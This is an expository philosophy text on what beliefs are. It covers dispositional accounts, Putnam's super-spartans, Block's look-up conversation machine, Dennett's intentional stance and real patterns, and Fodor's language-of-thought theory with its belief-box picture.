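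Owens also argues that ascribing a disposition can causally explain an action without picking out any internal state. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly agree in their discussion of character. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps to explain why he has no credit card debt, even though his conscientiousness is not an item inside him that interacts with his perceptions. They count this as an explanation, but not one that shows how a mechanism works.

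### People who hide their pain

If a mental state were just a disposition to behave, people who behaved alike in all circumstances would have to be alike in that state. Philosophers have tested this consequence with imaginary cases, including one about pain in Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965).

Putnam compared pain to a disease. When researchers found the virus that causes polio, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The meaning of the word hadn't changed, because "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms. A disease can also occur without its usual symptoms. Putnam thought that pain, likewise, is the normal cause of wincing and crying out, not the behavior itself.

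Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who think it shameful to show pain. They never flinch or sweat, though they will say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. To answer the objection that their children would still cry, he supposed that after millions of years their children are born able to talk and already share their parents' ideals. Finally, he imagined "super-super-spartans", who will not even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family, but he gives no sign of it.

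The conclusion that these people are in pain rests on the premise that a cause can exist without its usual effects. Putnam builds their pain into the story, so a behaviourist has to show that the story contradicts itself. She might say that they are disposed to scream, because they would scream if they stopped caring about their honour. But caring about honour is another mental state, so Chisholm and Geach's objection applies to this answer.

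Putnam also answered a possible behaviourist objection, that nobody could ever find out whether such people felt pain, by describing evidence other than behaviour. Suppose scientists detected waves from human brains and found a simple code that turned them into English sentences, which matched what people said they were thinking. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' brain waves into complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that they felt pain. Putnam imagined that this evidence could be overturned by a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled everyone.

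It doesn't matter much that no such community could exist. Putnam was attacking the claim that being in pain entails, by the meaning of the word, at least a normal tendency to behave in certain ways, and a coherent story is enough to refute a claim about meaning. One could tell a similar story about belief, in which everyone in a country privately doubts the official religion but never shows it. Neither story refutes Schwitzgebel's account, however, because his stereotypes include what people feel and think in private.

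### A machine that looks up its replies

Block described a machine that gives sensible replies in conversation but, he argued, has no mind, the reverse of the super-super-spartans, who have a mental state without the behaviour. He was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason, not cleverness.

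Nobody can type more than a certain number of sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long conversations. Block supposes that a huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they might write the replies that his imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. They record the results on tape, and the machine uses them as follows:

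1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Block estimates the size of the list from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

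(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree with just one reply to each remark. With Block's figures, only the judge's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the tree would still have (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

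Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he adds in a note that it has no mental states, so it has no beliefs either. One reason he gives is that its replies merely echo the programmers' intelligence. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. But his argument doesn't depend on the programmers, because he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come about by a cosmic accident. It depends on the premise that thought requires a certain richness in the processing that leads to behaviour, and that looking up entries in a list isn't rich enough.

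He admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. He doesn't require a mind to work like a human one, since he thinks Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent. One way to make the idea more concrete is to compare how a belief could be changed in a person and in the machine. If someone persuades Aunt Bertha that her nephew has moved to Leeds, that one change alters her answers to questions about his address, his train fares and whether he can come to lunch. To build the same change into the machine from the start, the programmers would have to rewrite an astronomical number of conversations separately, because nothing in the machine connects them. The table robot is the same kind of machine, with sensor readings in place of remarks.

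People who are sure that only behaviour matters can accept that the machine thinks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Block thinks the argument extends beyond conversation. If a robot's senses delivered a finite number of distinguishable signals, as a camera's dots do, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of signals it could receive in a lifetime.

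Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Even if the claim is instead a law of human psychology, he argues, the objection fails, because how large a memory can be depends on physical laws that could have been different while human psychology stayed the same. He also suggests that a smaller machine might do as well on the test as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, particularly if the test used Basic English, which has 850 words.

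A defender might fall back on the weaker claim that, in the actual universe, only intelligent things could have such a capacity. Block answers that if a certain kind of inner organisation explains why intelligence and the capacity occur together, then intelligence is that organisation and not the capacity. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson would reject the same inference about elasticity, which they distinguish from the molecules that explain it. But the weaker claim does explain why behaviour is such good evidence of thought. A system of any feasible size that can talk sensibly about whatever comes up can't store all its replies, so it must work them out somehow.

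Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the search for replies. Block points out that this definition makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system, which is his main point. He also doubts that it excludes every mindless machine. A computer might imitate a philosopher by calculating the movements of all the particles in his body, solving the same equations again and again without any such explosion. Block thinks this computer would not be doing philosophy, but acknowledges that his case for this is incomplete.

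Schwitzgebel's account could exclude the look-up machine as a believer without reference to richness. If the machine feels nothing, it lacks the phenomenal dispositions in the stereotype for any belief, though it might still fit part of the stereotype. But its conversation doesn't show whether it feels anything, and if feeling depends on how a system works inside, then whether the machine fully fits the stereotype depends partly on its internal processing.

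### A body controlled from Mars

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in 1983, with a human body in place of the teletype. Surgeons have removed the brain, and a computer on Mars controls the body by radio. The computer has a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human with a given past would do in response to given stimulation. The body therefore behaves as a person would in every situation. Peacocke judged that it has no beliefs or desires and is only a marionette.

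The distance of the controls isn't enough to support Peacocke's verdict about belief. If surgeons took out Maria's brain, kept it alive on Mars and connected it by radio to the nerves of her body on Earth, she would still believe that the last bus leaves at ten, and her belief would still help to explain why her body was running down the street. In Peacocke's case, by contrast, the responses come from a list, and nothing at the other end of the radio link works out what to do. His verdict therefore needs much the same premise as Block's verdict about intelligence, that looking up a response is not the right kind of process.

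Unlike Block's machine, the body would also react too slowly, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. It could not catch a ball or hold a normal conversation. Moving the computer to the next room would solve this problem, but the list would still be impossibly long. That impossibility does little to defend the view that belief just is a pattern of behavioural dispositions, because the view implies that the body would have beliefs if the list did exist.

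## Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

The body that Peacocke imagined would be easy to predict. An observer who assumed that it wanted to get home and believed the last bus left at ten could predict that it would run at two minutes to ten. Dennett (1981) claims in *True Believers* that being predictable in this way is what makes something a believer. On his account, a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. He adds that anything as versatile as a person must have a complex internal organisation, but he doesn't require observers to find an inner representation before they ascribe a belief.

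### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, or stances, that a player could use to predict a chess computer's next move.

From the physical stance, she would apply the laws of nature to the machine's exact physical state. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be too long to carry out, so people mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong. For example, they can predict that a computer full of flood water won't respond.

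From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and base her prediction on the program's instructions, assuming that every part works. People do the same when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Such predictions fail if a part breaks.

From the intentional stance, she would ask which move is most rational for a player with the computer's goals and its information about the board. She now assumes that the program is good at chess as well as in working order, so a weakness in its design can also make her prediction wrong. But according to Dennett, even in 1971 the best programs were too complicated for their designers to predict in any other way.

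In the same paper, Dennett wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer tries to explain or predict its behaviour. Newell's complaint that Dennett left the levels in the eye of the beholder fits this remark well. Ten years later, Dennett discouraged that reading, arguing that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works when they take it is an objective fact.

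The intentional stance gives observers predictions about people, animals and chess computers that they often can't get by any other practical method. Dennett pointed out that his audience could also treat the lectern in the room as believing that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and would correctly predict that it would stay put. He argued that the lectern doesn't count as a believer, because everybody already knew that it wouldn't move and could choose its beliefs to fit.

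### What a Martian would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people may need to talk of beliefs only because they cannot predict behaviour from physics. He imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict the closing prices days ahead without treating any broker as believing or wanting anything.

Dennett replied that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialled with a different finger or worded the order differently, or another person could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that all these movements would have placed the same order.

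The Martians could predict every result correctly by calculating each alternative separately. But they lack a generalisation that covers all the alternatives, just as a physicist who tracked every coin and cheque might never discover Gresham's law.

Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner telephone someone who is bringing the boss to dinner and ask them to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the car's whole journey, including how it slows down at a junction and avoids a crash. The Earthling's success would look like magic to him.

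### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to explain what sort of thing the Martians miss. He had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A lorry's centre of gravity is a mathematical point. An engineer can use it to work out whether the lorry will tip over on a slope, but she would find nothing special there if she cut the lorry open.

Philosophers criticised Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity from opposite sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, whereas Dretske thought they were real. Dennett responded with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. This point is also a clearly defined abstract object, but it is useless. He suggested that if centres of gravity deserve to be called real and the sock centre does not, it is because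 centres of gravity help people describe real forces clearly. He then used the idea of a pattern to make this notion of a good description more precise.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six small frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row his program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black bars across the frame. It also added random errors, or noise. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, and in others they are still visible despite heavy noise. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter of dots.

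Someone who wants to send one of these frames to a friend could send a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a bit map of any frame takes 900 bits. Or she could describe the bars and list the dots that are the wrong colour. Each dot's number takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If 1% of the dots are wrong, listing the nine exceptions takes only 90 bits.

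A simple list soon becomes too long, but a better code can take advantage of the fact that most dots are right. If p is the proportion of wrong dots, the best code needs on average about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

H(p), the binary entropy, is the average number of bits it takes to record whether a dot is right or wrong.

| Wrong dots | Listing their numbers | Best code |
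|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% (450 dots) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits. At 25% noise, the sender still saves up to 170 bits by describing the bars. At 50% noise, her message is slightly longer than the bit map because it describes bars that the exceptions then cancel.

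Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing much shorter than itself can specify it. By Dennett's criterion, the bars are real in a frame with 25% noise but not in frame F, although the same program produced both.

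People often don't need an exact copy, and "bars with 25% noise" may be all they want to know. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dots will be. Jones bets on the bars and allows for many errors. Brown makes fewer errors because he has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, but his calculations take much longer, and both get rich. Dennett thought that people make the same trade-off when they use folk psychology, accepting some mistakes in return for quick and easy predictions.

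### Gliders and a chess player made of dots

The frames don't change, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
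- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

In a row of three "on" cells with no other "on" cells around them, the middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

A glider is a group of five "on" cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, without updating the grid 400 times. The prediction holds only if nothing gets in the way. Stray cells can break up a glider, and a shape called an eater can destroy one in four ticks and then repair itself. The rule for the cells, by contrast, has no exceptions and does not refer to gliders or motion.

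Players can build larger things from such parts, and mathematicians have shown that a universal computer, which can run any program, is possible on the grid. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett supposed that such a computer was playing chess against itself. An observer who didn't know this would see only a haze of dots, but one who guessed it could predict the next few hundred thousand ticks by working out White's best move. Her predictions would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might damage the machine.

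### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett used these examples to place five philosophers in order, from the most to the least realist about beliefs:

1. Fodor holds what Dennett called "industrial-strength Realism". Beliefs are things in the head, and the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if a clearer version of it exists in the brain.
2. Donald Davidson thinks that the pattern in what people say and do is enough. Two good interpretations of a person are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.
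3. Dennett called his own view "mild realism". He agreed with Davidson about where the pattern is, but thought that two good interpretations could really conflict.
4. Richard Rorty thinks that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
5. Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs, and expects neuroscience to find a far better pattern.

Dennett answered Rorty by comparing folk psychology with astrology. Astrologers also see detailed patterns in human affairs, but people have got rich from those patterns only by selling them, never by betting on them. He answered Churchland by pointing out that a description of every neuron would predict more than folk psychology does but might be hardly shorter than the bit map. He wouldn't bet on a better general-purpose system, though he thought one was possible.

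### Two interpretations of Ella

To show how he differed from Davidson, Dennett imagined Brown and Jones again, this time interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants. Suppose each makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 940 of them, and are right about 870 and wrong about 70. They disagree about the other 60, and each is right about half of those, so each is right 900 times in total.

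One of their disagreements is about whether Ella will decide to kill herself. Brown predicts that she will, and she does. Dennett held that there might still be no further fact to show which of them had described her real beliefs, even though it seems obvious that Brown understood her better. Jones puts his mistake down to noise, just as Brown did when he expected Ella to order steak and she had lobster.

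Someone might reply that Ella's brain, in the last seconds, would have shown that Brown was right. Dennett accepted this, but said that both interpreters had chosen to ignore such details, and that similar signs would precede Brown's mistakes. He didn't think every interpretation was acceptable. A man who insists that Ella thought the gun was unloaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, is probably just wrong.

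The example requires that the 60 disagreements follow no pattern. If Brown tended to be right about Ella's moods and Jones about her meals, they could combine their methods and do better than either alone. It also assumes that Fodor is wrong, as Dennett acknowledged. If Ella's brain stored a sentence for each of her beliefs, those sentences would settle what she believes. The example therefore shows what follows if beliefs are only patterns in behaviour, but gives no independent reason to think they are. In *True Believers*, Dennett had called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings.

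### Whether too many patterns count as real

A slight regularity is enough to satisfy Dennett's criterion, even if it is uninteresting. If only 40% of the dots in a frame are black, a code that exploits this needs about 874 bits instead of 900, so "fewer black dots than white" would describe a real pattern.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern in data is real, then all of them are. Any data can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. For example, one could describe Dennett's bars as alternating black and white dots, plus a list of exceptions. But half the dots would be exceptions, so the description would be no shorter than a list of all the dots, and Dennett's criterion would exclude the pattern.

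McAllister replies that compression is the wrong test because it depends on the amount of noise. The same cause might produce the same pattern in two experiments, but if one had more interference, an unrelated pattern might compress its data better. This is a good objection if a real pattern has to be evidence of a particular structure in the world, as McAllister assumes. But Dennett was asking whether a pattern is present in some data, and he accepted that frame F had no visible bars, even though the same program printed them in the other frames.

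The length of a description also depends on the language. If two people have agreed to call the frames A to F, either can send a frame as a single letter, even if its dots are random. Dennett answered that a fair comparison needs a system that could transmit any frame. A system that named each of the 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames would need names as long as the bit map.

General-purpose programming languages can still differ in how briefly they describe the same thing, but never by more than the length of a program that translates between them. That length is negligible compared with a record of someone's behaviour over a lifetime, though it might exceed the length of the bit map for a single frame. The choice of language therefore affects Dennett's criterion less for large amounts of data than for small ones.

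McAllister also insists that what is real can't depend on people's interests or choices. Dennett accepted that interests affect which patterns people notice and use. Rewriting a noisy frame in another notation can stop people from seeing the bars, and other creatures might easily see patterns that people can't. But nobody's interests can make a description of random dots shorter than the bit map. This reply supports the claim that the patterns exist regardless of people's interests, but it doesn't help in Ella's case, where Dennett himself said that the choice between two real patterns was up to the observer.

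### Stricter versions of the criterion

James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea from beliefs to everything that exists. Ladyman summarises their view in *Patterns All The Way Up* as "to be is to be a real pattern". One of his examples is Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The law holds approximately for many different gases, so a scientist can use it without tracking the molecules. It fails if the volume changes too quickly, and the pattern doesn't exist if a huge container holds only a few particles.

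Ladyman and Ross's definition, which McAllister quotes from their 2007 book, adds two conditions to economical description. First, people must be able to use the pattern to predict cases beyond the original data. Second, no other real pattern may yield the same predictions with less computing. The lost sock centre presumably fails the first condition. Beliefs would fail the second if neuroscience found a simpler way to predict everything that folk psychology predicts.

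McAllister objects that the last condition leaves only one real pattern in any set of data, whereas oceanographers find several in measurements of sea level. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator, uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides and currents cause smaller local differences. But we can read the condition more generously, as ruling out only patterns that another pattern makes unnecessary. Nobody could work out the difference between Iceland and Sri Lanka from the bulge at the equator, so both patterns would remain.

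In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can faithfully convert the system's states into it. In the map robot, a high voltage in a corridor's memory cell means that the corridor is blocked, and this one short rule covers every corridor. By contrast, someone might claim that the clouds are playing chess and support this with a list that pairs each arrangement of clouds with a position in a game. The list would have to contain the whole game, so the chess would come from the list rather than the clouds.

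Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates this with brain scans of a dead salmon, in which researchers seemed to find activity. Scientists have to interpret a scanner's measurements before they can map a brain. Millhouse's criterion supports a stronger realism than Dennett's because it concerns how a pattern fits the system itself, as well as how much the pattern shortens a record of the system's behaviour.

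### Patterns in a predicting brain

No general method exists for finding the shortest description of a string. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses a more practical measure that compares particular models of the data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

He illustrates it with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit that a model gets wrong and ignoring the bits needed for the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" uses 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" uses 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. The second model is the best of these three, but he doesn't consider "repeat 01101110 twice", which makes no errors and takes only 8 bits, so a pattern can exist even if it isn't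 among the models that anyone has compared.

The measure is closely related to probability. In an ideal code, something with probability P takes −log<sub>2</sub> P bits, so likely things have short descriptions. Suppose one model has a prior probability of 1/8 and gives the data a probability of 1/16. Describing the model takes 3 bits and describing the data takes 4, for a total of 7. A rival with a prior probability of 1/2 that gives the data a probability of 1/256 takes 1 + 8 = 9 bits. By Bayes' rule, the first model is four times as probable as its rival, which matches the 2-bit difference in total length. The most probable model is always the one with the shortest total description.

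According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce the errors in its predictions. Gładziejewski argues that a brain working this way would extract real patterns from that input, including the patterns people experience as doors, tigers and selves. He adds that a brain in a vat with exactly the same input would find the same patterns, so his realism is about the structure of experience and not about what lies behind it.

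If Gładziejewski is right, his theory helps explain how people come to see one another as believers. An observer's brain might model the people around her as having beliefs and desires because this is an efficient way to predict them. But the theory is about the observer's brain, so she could have an inner model of the circuit robot in which it knows that the corridor is blocked, even if the robot contains no representation of the corridor. Gładziejewski also assumes, without trying to show, that brains literally contain such models.

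### What produces the pattern

Fodor thought that such a successful pattern needed an explanation inside the head. In Dennett's description of this view, folk psychology works because the brain contains the same pattern in a purer form, which various accidents then obscure. The program produced the frames in the same way, first specifying perfect bars and then adding noise.

To show that there are other possibilities, Dennett made more frames using a program that specified no bars. It scattered black dots most thickly around five positions, with fewer and fewer between them. It then repeatedly chose a small strip of dots at random and recoloured the whole strip to match the majority of its dots. This produced fairly sharp bars. A careful viewer can tell these frames from the first set because more of the edges are a dot out of place, but "bars" is still a good short description of both.

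He thought that evolution and learning could make people behave rationally without storing the rules of rationality, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Language might make some desires appear more precise. In *True Believers*, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If the customer had to name a number, he would seem to have a far more exact desire than he had when he came in.

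This answers those who require a matching pattern inside the head, but not those who require only some inner explanation, because the strips and the majority rule are a mechanism too. In 1981, Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's inner language to be correct, since he couldn't see how else a finite brain could cope with so many situations. He insisted only that this would be a further discovery, which people could doubt without doubting the pattern in behaviour.

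Some readers concluded that on this view beliefs don't cause anything. Dennett answered with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there would come to believe that lunch was free, and changing its wording would affect the crowd more than changing its colour. He argued that anyone who discovers a regularity like this has found a causal power, since experimenters can vary one thing and see what happens to another.

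However, that evidence comes from varying the sign, not from the length of a description. Barometer readings allow a shorter description of a year's storms, but holding the needle still doesn't prevent a storm. Ladyman similarly thinks that gliders in the Game of Life are not genuine causes, and that the real mechanism is hidden in the computer running the game. Dennett's criterion can therefore establish that Maria's behaviour at the party contains a pattern of belief, but not whether her belief causes her to leave.

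## Beliefs as stored representations

On Fodor's account, Maria's belief about the last bus caused her to leave the party, because the belief was an item inside her, as real as the mark in the map robot's memory. This view, called intentional realism, holds that people have inner states that are about things, that these states cause behaviour, and that the generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of them. If Fodor is right, a knowledge-level description of Maria names some of the causes of what she did.

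### Sentences that a machine can reason with

In Fodor's theory, to believe that the last bus leaves at ten is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. The sentence is in what Fodor called the language of thought, not in English or any other spoken language. Thinking, on this theory, is a sequence of such sentences in which earlier ones cause later ones.

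A process is computational, in this sense, if it responds to the form of the sentences and not to what they mean. Suppose that Maria's brain contains these two:

- IF IT IS TEN TO TEN THEN I MUST GO
- IT IS TEN TO TEN

Suppose it also contains a mechanism that looks for any pair of sentences with the forms "if P then Q" and "P" and adds Q, an inference logicians call modus ponens. The mechanism will add I MUST GO. It doesn't need any information about buses, because it only has to detect that the same string of symbols occurs once by itself and once after IF.

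Fodor used this idea to explain why causal relations between thoughts so often match logical ones. Maria's first two thoughts cause the third, and the third also follows from them. The form of an inner sentence is a physical property, so it can have effects, and it also makes the inference valid. If thoughts were simply states with causal powers, like the charge in the circuit robot's capacitor, this match would be a coincidence.

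This argument shows how a physical system could reason, but not that people reason this way. Block's conversation machine would also reply sensibly to "if P then Q" and "P", but its list of stored conversations would be impossibly long, whereas a mechanism for modus ponens can be small. The argument is therefore strongest as a challenge to find another mechanism small enough to fit inside a head.

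There is also some experimental evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Flashing up a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice then made people quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing up an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. This is what we would expect if people applied modus ponens automatically, since "there is a 3" doesn't follow from the sentence and an 8. An association between the digits could also run in one direction, just as most people find the alphabet easier to recite forwards than backwards. However, anyone who favours this explanation has to explain how reading one sentence creates the association at once and in the right direction.

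### Thoughts with parts

Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. Fodor called this feature of thought systematicity. If each thought were a separate state without parts, there could easily be people who were capable of one thought and not the other. If thoughts are sentences, these two consist of the same parts in a different order.

A related argument starts from the number of thoughts people can have. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences of the form "the tiger sees the mouse". Nobody has learned these one by one, but a person who has the parts and a rule for combining them can form any of these sentences when needed.

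If stored beliefs have parts, that would also explain how someone can believe something about a thing under one name but not under another. Suppose Maria believes that the last bus leaves at ten but has no idea when the number 7 leaves, even though the number 7 is the last bus. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, she has two inner names for one bus and has not connected them. They object that a dispositionalist can only report that Maria behaves differently when people call the bus by its number, and can't explain why.

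But a representation can have parts without being a sentence. Someone who can draw a map with the kitchen north of the mailroom can also draw one with the mailroom north of the kitchen, so maps are systematic too. Sentences differ from maps mainly in having words such as "not", "or" and "if". The map robot can mark a corridor as blocked, but its list cannot record that one of two corridors is blocked without recording which one. People often have beliefs of this kind. The case for inner sentences in particular therefore depends on whether thoughts contain something like these logical words.

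In a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people made a pile of spades and clubs much faster, and with fewer mistakes, than a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, although the two piles contain exactly the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of people's beliefs about the task. Someone who believes that she must collect spades and clubs can match a spade to her belief immediately, but someone who believes that she must collect non-diamonds and non-hearts has to translate first. This supports the view that the second belief is a structured representation containing something like "not". However, people may have been repeating the English instruction to themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that beliefs they are not thinking about have the same structure.

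Other results the two philosophers cite are less specific. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" more quickly than an unrelated word such as "tree". This suggests that the mind stores connections between concepts, but it does not show that the concepts combine into sentences.

Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum defended the language of thought again in 2023. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites their paper and Fodor's work for this popular version of representationalism, and also mentions its main rival, models in which information is spread across a network. Also in 2023, Schwitzgebel accused representationalists of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". He had made a similar complaint ten years earlier, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answered it with social psychology findings on how beliefs change, including the work on cognitive dissonance described below.

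### What the belief box claims

Philosophers often present Fodor's theory with a picture that Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981. In this picture, the head contains a box for beliefs and a box for desires, and a person believes something when a sentence with that meaning is in her belief box. Maria believes that the last bus leaves at ten, so she has THE LAST BUS LEAVES AT TEN in her belief box. Someone who wants the last bus to leave at ten has the same sentence in his desire box.

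The boxes in the picture stand for ways of using a sentence. They illustrate the claim that different attitudes can use the same representation, which would explain why anyone who can believe something can also hope for it, doubt it or fear it. Suppose an engineer gives the map robot an arm for closing doors and a list of jobs. The entry "door 3: shut" in its list of the building's present state makes the planner avoid door 3. A different program uses the list of jobs, where the same entry makes the robot drive to door 3 and shut it.

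Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the picture because it suggests that all beliefs are together in one place. The theory doesn't require that. The robot's two lists could be mixed together on the same disk, with a label on each entry, and a person's beliefs could be in many separate stores that contradict each other. So it would not count against Fodor if neuroscientists found no single brain region where beliefs are stored.

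Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people literally store beliefs, in the same sense that computers store representations. It would count against their theory if nothing in the brain both lasted while a person was thinking about other things and could be used again in new inferences.

### A queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped people predict the program's play, but the program contained no statement that it should get its queen out early. It might, for example, have scored each position by the number of squares its pieces could reach. A queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece, so moves that freed the queen would tend to score well. If this counts as thinking that the queen should come out early, a system can have a belief without containing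 a representation of what it believes.

Fodor replied that his theory requires explicit representations only in the core cases, where a belief takes part in a process of thinking. If the program had compared "the queen should come out early" with "moving the queen now would lose a pawn" and decided to wait, it would have needed an internal representation of each consideration. But it never took such a step, so the designer's remark described the overall result of the program's calculations rather than a representation used in them.

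This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of what intentional realism seemed to offer. One could predict the program's moves from the remark about the queen in the same way as from a remark about a core belief. This supports Clancey's warning against inferring mechanisms from descriptions.

Fodor needed to restrict the theory in any case, because a system can't represent every rule it follows. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q" but won't accept Q until Achilles writes down another premise, "if P, and if P then Q, then Q". The tortoise then demands a further premise connecting all of these to Q, and so on without end. A machine that had to consult a stored statement of modus ponens before applying modus ponens would have the same problem, because it would need another rule for applying the statement.

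At some point, then, a machine must do what a rule requires simply because of how it works. Fodor accepted this. In his theory, a system's rules may be stored or built in, but the system must represent the thoughts that the rules operate on. MYCIN, the medical program, had both kinds of rule. Its rules about infections were stored in memory, while the rules for comparing symbols were built into the computer's circuits. Similarly, "Maria reasons by modus ponens" could be true without referring to any sentence in her head, even if "Maria believes that the last bus leaves at ten" does refer to one.

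### How many beliefs about the planets

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three ways of having a belief. An occurrent belief is one that a person is currently thinking about. A standing belief is one that she has stored but isn't thinking about. A tacit belief is one that she has never considered but would agree with at once, because it follows easily from what she already believes. Dennett's example was that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats.

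Tacit beliefs are a problem for the view that every belief is a stored sentence. Schwitzgebel believes that there are eight planets. He also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, and that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number. The list is endless, so nobody could store all of it. But if he stores only some of it, it is hard to say which beliefs he has.

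Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer this question. Retrieving a stored sentence should normally take less time than inferring a new one. So if someone has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", she should judge the first faster than the second. If a statement uses a concept she lacks, she won't be able to judge it until she acquires the concept.

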